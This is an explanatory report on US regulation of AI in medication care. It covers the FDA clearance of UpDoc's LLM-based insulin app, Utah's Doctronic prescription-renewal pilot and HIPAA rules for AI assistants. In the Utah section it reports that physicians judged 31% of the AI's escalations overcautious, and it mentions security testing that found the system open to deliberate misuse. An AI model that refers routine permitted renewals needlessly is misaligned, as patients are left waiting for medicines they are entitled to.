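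In human factors studies, researchers watch intended users operate a product and look for mistakes that could cause harm. UpDoc's participants were clinicians who manage diabetes care and adults with type 2 diabetes whose experience with technology and with managing their condition varied. The FDA concluded that people could use the app without errors that might compromise safety or treatment. The agency did not publish the number of participants or their ages, so we can't tell whether anyone like the invented patient took part.

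UpDoc also supplied evidence of software verification and validation, which check that a program meets its specification and suits its purpose. A risk analysis covered possible software failures and their clinical consequences, and a cybersecurity assessment covered the app's connections and data handling. The FDA expected documentation for software of "major" concern, the highest level in its 2005 guidance, because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient.

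Hygieia, the maker of d-Nav, had submitted the same four kinds of evidence in 2018, for an app with a keypad. Muoio, in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, reports that a randomised trial of the d-Nav service with 181 patients was published in the *Lancet* in 2019. But d-Nav's 510(k) summary does not include that trial in its performance evidence, and the service tested included a small team of health professionals.

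UpDoc's public file does not describe any tests of the language model itself. The FDA's decision summary does not mention an LLM or AI. It gives no figures for how often the agent misheard a reading, missed a symptom or misstated a dose, and Innolitics found no public FDA record of which model the product uses. UpDoc may have given the FDA such results in confidence, since the FDA refers to testing "across anticipated use scenarios". A home-care agency considering the app would have to ask UpDoc for them.

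### The earlier Stanford trial

A randomised trial has tested the idea, but the clearance was not based on it, and the FDA's decision summary does not cite it. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial of a voice app at four Stanford primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive, but the app was a different product, built on Amazon's Alexa. It followed fixed rules based on published guidelines and did not use an LLM.

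The researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the voice app or usual care, 16 to each, and followed them for eight weeks. A clinician chose the starting dose, target range and adjustment rules for each person using the app. These participants then spent about two minutes a day telling a smart speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and it told them their next dose. The usual-care group also had a smart speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log.

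| Result over eight weeks | Voice app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| People who reached their glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Recorded insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The groups differed by 56 percentage points in the share of people who reached the glucose goal, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 21 to 91. The measured gap in adherence may be larger than the real one, because some people in the usual-care group may have taken their insulin without logging it. Average glucose in that group also got worse during the trial, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge could have exaggerated the app's benefit.

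The most plausible explanation for the result is that people using the app had their doses adjusted much more often. The trial did not compare voice with another kind of dosing app, so it cannot show whether conversation made the difference. Its oldest participant was 74, four years younger than the invented patient. The trial supports frequent, rule-based adjustment at home, but it provides no evidence about how reliably an LLM would collect the readings.

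### Changes without a new application

Software changes often, and a new 510(k) application for every significant update would be slow. The FDA therefore also authorised a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc, which lists changes the company may later make without another application. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but numbers only five, and UpDoc's own summary also has five:

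1. **Default values and definitions**, such as the usual target range, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set and the symptoms the app recognises.
2. **Insulin products**, including newly approved insulins and updated dose ranges.
3. **Dosing features**, such as counting carbohydrates, correcting a high reading before a meal, or using a sliding scale that ties the dose to the current reading.
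4. **The interface**, including its layout and new languages such as Spanish or Mandarin.
5. **Ways of entering data**, such as importing readings from Apple HealthKit or adding voice commands.

The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and no change may alter the core clinical decision-making. The updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly. Clinical experts must review changes, and the company must tell users about them. If UpDoc departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new 510(k). The FDA warns that selling the changed device without one would break federal device law.

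Some of the permitted changes are substantial. For example, raising the highest dose a clinician can set removes a safeguard against typing errors. Carbohydrate counting would also require more effort from patients, although d-Nav already offered it. UpDoc's summary describes the third category more narrowly than the FDA's does, as expanding dosing options "within the cleared dosing logic".

The plan also suits a calculator better than a conversational agent. An engineer can check that 20 plus 2 is always 22, but no finite set of tests can cover everything a patient might say. The plan groups adding Mandarin with changes to icons and layout, but a Mandarin version could require the agent to understand symptoms in a language it has never handled for this purpose. No published category explicitly covers replacing the language model. If UpDoc's supplier withdrew the model, the company would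 probably have to assess the replacement under the ordinary rules for software changes to determine whether it needed to file a new application.

### How far does the precedent go?

Some lawyers and consultants think other developers can follow the path set by the clearance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* calls it a viable route for products with patient-facing LLMs, but cautions that later decisions will depend on each product's function, safety and efficacy. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that another law firm, Nixon Law Group, considers it a possible "regulatory blueprint". Innolitics advises developers to choose one narrow function, find a suitable predicate and keep the clinical logic separate from the conversation.

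The strongest support for this view is that the FDA did not send UpDoc through De Novo review, the route for new kinds of low- or medium-risk device with no predicate. Other companies can now cite UpDoc as a predicate for their own devices. The agency also continues to clear apps that send patients their doses. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports one such clearance in September 2026, although that clearance alone doesn't extend the precedent for LLMs.

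*The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, reads the decision more narrowly, arguing that UpDoc succeeded by keeping the language model away from dosing decisions. The FDA has therefore not accepted an LLM that chooses a dose, because UpDoc did not ask it to. The agency's conduct supports this reading. In August 2026, eight months after the clearance, the FDA was still asking how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and evaluate them before sale. By November it had received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

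The narrower reading fits the public record better, but developers can still learn from it. A company could plausibly propose a similar app for blood pressure tablets if a clinician set every step and a fixed program applied them, though the company would need a suitable predicate and its own evidence. UpDoc's clearance would be little help to the maker of an LLM that read the invented patient's records and decided to replace her insulin with another drug. That maker would probably need De Novo review or premarket approval, the more demanding route for the highest-risk devices.

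That boundary could still move. Steptoe expects companies to let the model make slightly more of the decision with each new product, and the 510(k) route may make this easier because each product can become the predicate for the next. The FDA can stop this whenever a change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, but it has to recognise which change in a series of small ones does so.

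UpDoc's press release, republished by its investor Cathay Innovation as *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform* (2026), also describes arranging laboratory tests and coordinating care. The FDA cleared the software only to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, so these other functions need their own legal basis. In September 2026 UpDoc won an award of up to $9.2 million from ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, to build an autonomous AI agent for heart failure. According to Pennic's *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (2026), the plan is for the FDA to authorise that agent as well.

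## May an AI system renew a prescription?

In most of the United States, an AI system may not renew a prescription on its own, because the law gives that decision to licensed professionals. Utah made a temporary exception in January 2026, when it launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors are meant to check fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on, but seven months after the launch a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

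### Who may prescribe

A refill is a further supply that the prescriber has already authorised, so the pharmacist can dispense it without a new decision. A renewal is a new authorisation after the refills run out, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Renewing a prescription requires someone to decide whether the patient should continue the medicine at the same dose. Utah is testing whether software can make that decision.

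Federal law generally lets pharmacists dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and the states decide whom to license. Utah has extended prescribing beyond doctors to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, all of whom are human. The invented patient's visiting nurse generally could not renew the apixaban prescription either without an advanced qualification.

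### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the office, the state's licensing division and the company all signed it in October 2025. The licensing division promised that for 12 months it would not:

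- pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription;
- enforce some telehealth rules, including the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient;
- discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient.

The last promise shows that the parties expected a licensed person's name to appear on the prescription. But in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials called Doctronic "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills".

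Federal law, privacy law and an injured patient's right to sue all still apply, and Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs. The pilot's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, so it can continue only under the agreement's single extension of up to 12 more months.

### From request to pharmacy

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, describes a renewal in five steps:

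1. The patient creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity.
3. The AI checks the dispensing record held by Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
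4. It asks why she takes the medicine, whether it is working, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, recent laboratory tests and everything else she takes.
5. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

The AI must also escalate if it finds conflicting information or a case too complex for its guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

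The agreement lists 192 medicines. The AI may not renew anything else, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The invented patient could therefore ask for apixaban or metformin but not insulin. Her penicillin allergy would hardly matter, since the list contains no penicillins. The list does include ibuprofen, so the same person could request both ibuprofen and apixaban, and the AI's interaction check would have to catch the combination.

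### How many cases do doctors review?

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The signed agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes, so the threshold is 250 patients in total. Some of those patients will renew several medicines, so doctors may review more than 250 renewals. Published accounts disagree about the threshold, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts it at 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean far more checking.

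Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the company may be describing a later version.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. State officials have since promised that phase two will begin only after the system shows "consistent safety" in phase one. They will judge how much agreement counts as consistent.

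### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab work.

The rate at which physicians agreed with the recommended renewals is reported as either 91% or 97%. The first reviewing physician agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those remaining cases. The rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it.

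TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Combining these percentages gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 requests:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second was satisfied | 4 |
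| Renew | Neither was satisfied | 2 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better guide to performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Some physicians might also have questioned the approved cases, but nobody reviewed those again. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, fairly points out that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. But agreement doesn't show that a decision is right, since two doctors can agree and both be wrong if neither knows about the ibuprofen.

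The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in the result. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about non-prescription painkillers, the interview would still look complete, and the reviewer might approve the renewal. The state has since begun an independent review, which will be more useful if its reviewers can contact patients or read their EHRs.

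News reports give the results as percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Because the pilot was still in phase one, it should have covered no more than 250 patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, records no reports of serious incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its AI and the clinicians disagreed. Outside security testing found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office believes the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

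This is only partly reassuring. If 250 patients had completed the process without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Doctors also approved all of those renewals, so the record cannot show what would happen without their approval. At three months, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Should the AI have to read the patient's health record?

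Doctronic checks a dispensing record, not an EHR. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require EHR access. It listed information that a dispensing record does not reliably contain: laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses such as kidney disease, hospital discharge summaries, and a doctor's notes on monitoring or missed doses. A prescription may still look active even though a specialist stopped the medicine last week.

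Dispensing records also lack allergy details. A patient's failure to collect a medicine again is at most a hint that she reacted badly to it, because she may have stopped due to the price. A doctor would write a reaction after a single dose in the EHR, but the pharmacy's list doesn't describe it, so the AI has to rely on the patient's memory.

The office set out three options:

- **Option A** would make the record compulsory. On the first or second visit to the platform, the patient would have to let Doctronic retrieve her EHR or accept a free video appointment, after which Doctronic would create a record of its own.
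- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend the same two choices. A patient could refuse both and still get a renewal, but the company would record her reason.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose Option B for three reasons. It believed requiring access to patients' records would add little safety, because the medicine list already excluded the riskiest drugs and doctors were reviewing every renewal. It also argued that many conventional renewals rely on equally little information. And it wanted to learn how the system performs with a real population and why patients decline to share their records.

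It raised the concern that Option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of adults in Utah. That figure overstates how many would be excluded, because people without a doctor could still take the free video appointment. Option A would exclude only those who refused the appointment or could not manage it.

The case for relying on doctors' review is even weaker, because doctors review decisions in advance only during phase one. The EHR would matter most after that, when nobody checks the decision before the patient receives the medicine.

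The medicine list does not remove the need for records either. The office says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes metformin, which the same memorandum links to kidney tests.

### Do ordinary renewals use better records?

The office's best argument is its comparison with conventional care. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a full record. In a busy practice, a covering clinician may work through a queue of renewal requests with only a brief look at each patient's recent tests. For years, telehealth companies have renewed long-term medicines for people they do not otherwise treat. Utah also lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval.

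The office conceded that this comparison was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, but a text conversation offers neither an examination nor that familiarity. More importantly, the office accepted that long-term records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which is the purpose of Doctronic's renewals. A doctor may need little history to treat a new injury, but whether a 78-year-old should stay on the same dose of apixaban depends partly on how her kidney function has changed over the past year.

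The closest comparison is the queue of renewal requests in a doctor's office, and the memorandum has no precise national figures on how carefully doctors review them. Even a hurried doctor in the patient's own practice can open the patient's chart if something looks odd. The argument therefore shows that ordinary care is often poor. That is a reason to improve the records available to everyone, but it doesn't show that the AI can safely do without them.

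There is still a case for flexibility, because some patients will go without their medicine if renewal is too difficult, and a gap in apixaban can lead to a clot. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal service could prevent only some of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions, but that figure includes cost, which an AI renewal does not solve.

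### Extra conditions for riskier medicines

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had questioned several drugs on the list. The memorandum proposed these changes in response:

| Medicine | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it, and other drugs of its type, from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every renewal; escalate after any "yes"; limit the first supply to 30 days; require a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year; hold current laboratory results before release |
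| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No renewal by the AI alone |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

The state appears to have adopted at least some of this. Its slides for the medical board list improved EHR requirements, a clearer process for certain drugs and the removal of one medicine. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 medicines, one fewer than in the agreement. The removed medicine is most likely flecainide, although the slides do not name it.

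### Renewing the invented patient's apixaban

Suppose the woman lives in Utah and has a week of apixaban left. She verifies her identity and photographs the box. Surescripts lists her apixaban, metformin and insulin, but not the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket.

Under the proposed conditions, the AI must then ask about interacting drugs, including NSAIDs. If she mentions ibuprofen, a physician must take over. This is the right result because the physician can ask how often she takes it, whether she has noticed any bleeding, and what else might help her pain. A doctor clearing a queue of requests might never have learned of the ibuprofen, so in this respect a thorough AI interview could be safer than ordinary practice.

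However, the memorandum refers to "recent initiation" of interacting drugs. A woman who has taken ibuprofen for years could truthfully answer no to "Have you recently started any new painkillers?" Doctronic should ask whether she takes any painkillers and list common brand names, because many people do not know that theirs is an NSAID. The general review of everything she takes could also reveal the ibuprofen, if she thinks of it as a medicine.

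Suppose she stops the ibuprofen and the physician approves the apixaban. Her first supply would last 30 days. At about day 90 she would have to see a physician, who would check her kidney function and whether she still needs the drug.

Under Option B she may refuse to share her EHR, but the laboratory condition could make it hard to refuse if she needs apixaban renewed. Doctronic must have current laboratory results before it releases the drug, and Surescripts does not supply them. If she refused, she would have to provide the results another way or take a new test.

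Her metformin has no such condition. The AI must ask whether she has had the appropriate tests, but if she refuses access to her EHR, it may have to rely on her answer alone. This gap is harder to justify because the memorandum sets a stricter rule for apixaban, and kidney function matters for both drugs. She would still need her own prescriber for the insulin.

### Who is liable for a mistake?

The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's public terms of service seemed designed to limit that right. The company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

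In the May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause. It also proposed that the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the cap on damages should not apply to AI renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The state's slides list updated terms to "clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

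Changing the terms removes one obstacle for an injured patient, but courts have not settled who is responsible when an AI system renews the wrong drug. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had mostly not yet considered the question. Doctronic has bought what it calls a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. Insurance helps only if the patient can establish a claim, and the named prescriber may argue that the company made the decision. The state has promised not to discipline that prescriber merely for allowing their name to be used.

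### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. This is surprising because, under the agreement, Doctronic was supposed to share its performance results with the board.

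State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and said its members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. But they invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

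The reply addresses the immediate danger but not the board's main objection, which is to renewals without a doctor. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction and expressed concern about any AI that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". By phase three, doctors could leave at least 90% of renewals unchecked.

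The board's position also has a weakness. Its letter describes how renewals ought to work, but many get only a quick glance, according to the office's memorandum. A fair trial would compare the AI with the care patients actually get and measure bleeding, hospital admissions and missed doses in both groups. The pilot's published results contain no such comparison.

### The FDA and Congress

Utah cannot waive federal law, and software that renews a prescription without professional review is probably a medical device, as explained earlier. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

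Another edition of the same story, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That gives Doctronic some assurance, but less than makers of medication reminders get from the FDA's written enforcement policy. The signal does not settle whether the system is a device, and the agency could change its position after an injury.

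The Healthy Technology Act would let an AI system count as a licensed practitioner under federal drug law if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in the House in January 2025, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Even if the bill became law, Doctronic might not qualify, because it relies on a temporary promise not to enforce the rules, which is not obviously a statute authorising it to prescribe.

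The bill had not changed federal law by July 2026, when the Associated Press still described prescribing as restricted to licensed professionals. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### More pilots in Utah and other states

Utah has gone ahead with further pilots, including one with another company, Legion (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In October 2026 the state announced three more. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

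The most significant pilot is Nolla Health's, because its AI can start a treatment as well as renew one. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the pilot covers creams and other topical treatments for adults with non-severe acne. The AI examines photographs of the face and must choose from approved treatment plans. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves prescriptions before the AI issues them. For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions each day after the AI has issued them. In the final stage, physicians check a weekly sample.

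The other two had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on 8 October. August AI will authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women.

Officials defended the Doctronic pilot in April partly by saying that its AI could not start new prescriptions. Within six months they had authorised another AI system that could. Acne cream is much less dangerous than apixaban, so the decision may be reasonable in itself. But it fits Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which an accepted system gains new powers with less scrutiny than it first received. By the time the state prepared its slides for the medical board, it had about 40 more proposals to assess.

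Oversight is also changing. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October announcement included outside evaluators. Bruce reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Their involvement could make it easier to check an AI's decisions against patients' full records, if the health systems agree to share the records for that purpose.

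Other states have the legal means to run similar experiments. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Delaware among the states with a regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing products under relaxed rules. A state with a sandbox must still agree to waive its licensing rules for a particular AI product before that product can prescribe. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal sandbox with waivers lasting up to ten years.

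Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services instead. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who criticises Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), wants AI systems to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors must. Utah's slides include a version of this idea, in which the FDA evaluates training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division provides continuing enforcement. Under that model, an AI would have to show it was competent before it could renew a prescription for a drug such as apixaban without supervision.

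## Which US privacy rules protect the records?

In the United States, the privacy rules for a medication list depend on who holds it, not how sensitive it is. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies when the invented patient's home-care agency or its contractor holds her list. It normally does not apply when she uploads the same list to a consumer chatbot. Her protection then comes from the company's promises, consumer protection law and, in some states, a health data law.

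HIPAA's "covered entities" are health plans, clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and care providers that bill insurers electronically or send certain other electronic transactions. Identifiable health information that they or their contractors hold is "protected health information". The patient's agency bills Medicare electronically, so it is a covered entity. An agency that sends paid companions and bills families directly might not be, even if its staff keep an identical list.

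### When the agency runs the assistant

HIPAA lets the agency use protected health information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", such as quality checks. If the agency runs an assistant on its own computers and the nurse uses it to compare the patient's medication lists before a visit, that use is part of treatment. The patient can ask the agency to keep her records out of the assistant, but the agency generally does not have to agree.

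For most purposes, the agency must limit itself to the minimum necessary information, but this limit does not apply when a provider requests or receives records for treatment. The patient's doctor can therefore send the agency her full notes, including the kidney tests, without first deciding which pages the nurse needs.

That exception does not cover how the agency uses the records internally. The agency must decide which staff need which information, and it should limit its assistant's access in the same way. A function that reminds the patient to take apixaban needs the drug, dose and time, but not a psychiatric history from the 1990s. A summary for the nurse may need almost everything. Giving an LLM the whole record for every task is often easier for developers, but it is hard to justify under this rule.

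### When a vendor runs it

Most agencies will probably buy an assistant instead of building one. A vendor that handles protected health information for the agency is a business associate and must follow HIPAA too. Their contract lists the permitted uses and requires the vendor to protect the records, report breaches, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible. The contract must also be consistent with the agency's minimum-necessary policy, so the treatment exception does not give the vendor unlimited access.

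If the vendor sends the records to another company's LLM, that company is usually also a business associate and needs its own contract with the vendor. The large AI companies sell products for this purpose. Anthropic offers health organisations products it calls "HIPAA-ready", although the government does not certify products as HIPAA-compliant. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the current help page for its consumer health feature, directs providers to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians. The consumer feature does not come with a business associate contract, so a nurse who pasted the patient's list into her own consumer account would probably break the privacy rules, even if the agency had licensed the same model for its staff.

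### Can the vendor train its model on her records?

HIPAA has no separate rule for training AI, so how it protects the records depends on whose purpose the training serves and whether they still identify the patient.

| What the vendor wants to do | Usual position under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| Check the patient's list for her nurse | Allowed under the contract, as treatment |
| Measure and correct the assistant's errors for the agency | Allowed under the contract, as the agency's health care operations |
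| Train a product for other customers on her identifiable records | Needs her written authorisation |
| Train that product on de-identified records | Allowed if the contract lets the vendor de-identify them |

The boundary between the second and third rows is uncertain. A contract may let a business associate use records for its own "proper management and administration", and a vendor could argue that this includes improving its software. The argument is weak if the vendor sells the improved model to others. An agency can avoid the dispute by prohibiting the vendor, in the contract, from training models on the records. The best time to do this is before sharing any records, because what a model has learned from them is hard to remove even if the vendor deletes the files.

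HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified records, which an organisation can produce in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and exact dates, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Under the first method, the organisation could keep the patient's three prescribed medicines and her age, because only ages over 89 need grouping. But removing exact dates would make it harder to train a model to detect that she had collected her apixaban two weeks late.

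Free-text notes are harder to de-identify. A remark about "the retired headteacher with the parrot" contains no name or number but could identify the patient to people in her town. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* reports that critics of consumer health chatbots also worry that someone could re-identify patients by combining de-identified records with other datasets.

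### Security and the delayed revision

HIPAA's Security Rule requires both the agency and the vendor to carry out a risk analysis, an accurate and thorough assessment of threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic records they hold. For a medication assistant, the agency should therefore ask who could steal the medication list, whether the software could change a dose in it, and what the nurse would do if the system failed during a visit.

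The current rule leaves organisations some choice over how to protect records. Encryption, for example, is "addressable", which means an organisation can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. On 6 January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed removing most of that choice. The revision would generally require encryption and multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology, including AI software that handles patient records.

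The revision to the HIPAA Security Rule is not law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish, but notes that such dates are only projections. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that the existing rule applies in the meantime.

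The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a contractor that processes claims and prescriptions, gives agencies good reason not to wait. Attackers entered its systems through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They stole data on about 190 million people, including patients who had never heard of the company, and many pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions for weeks.

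### How the patient gets her own list

HIPAA gives patients the right to see and copy their records, including their medicines and allergies. Providers have had 30 days to respond and could extend that once by another 30. On 19 November 2026, HHS published a new Privacy Rule that shortens the deadline to 15 days, as Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The rule also makes transfers to personal health apps free and requires providers to publish online what they charge for other copies. According to Scripps News' *Getting your medical records could soon be faster under new HIPAA rule* (2026), it also expands the ways patients can receive and share their information.

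The new rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. HIPAA's general provisions give organisations 180 days after that to comply unless a rule sets a different date. Patients may therefore be unable to insist on the shorter deadline until mid-July 2027.

Even 15 days is too long to wait if she has a question about tablets she is due to take tonight. An app that connects to her provider's patient portal can get the records much faster, and OpenAI tells users that syncing may take only a few minutes. These apps connect through the standard interfaces that federal rules require in certified record software.

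The patient can also tell her provider to send records directly to someone else. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court limited that right to electronic copies of records in an EHR. If the agency keeps a paper medication chart in her kitchen, she may have to copy it and pass it on herself.

A healthcare provider generally cannot refuse to send a patient's records to an app because it objects to the app's privacy terms. The provider is not responsible for what the app does with the records afterwards, unless the app works on the provider's behalf. HIPAA stops protecting the records once they reach an independent app.

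Companies in this business want transfers to be even easier. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the rule but want simpler identity checks and records that AI can use. Valdes runs b.well, which connected medical records to the first version of ChatGPT Health, so her company benefits from such transfers. She has a point about identity checks, because a 78-year-old may give up if each provider's portal needs a separate login. But a weak check could let a relative or a thief download all of a patient's records.

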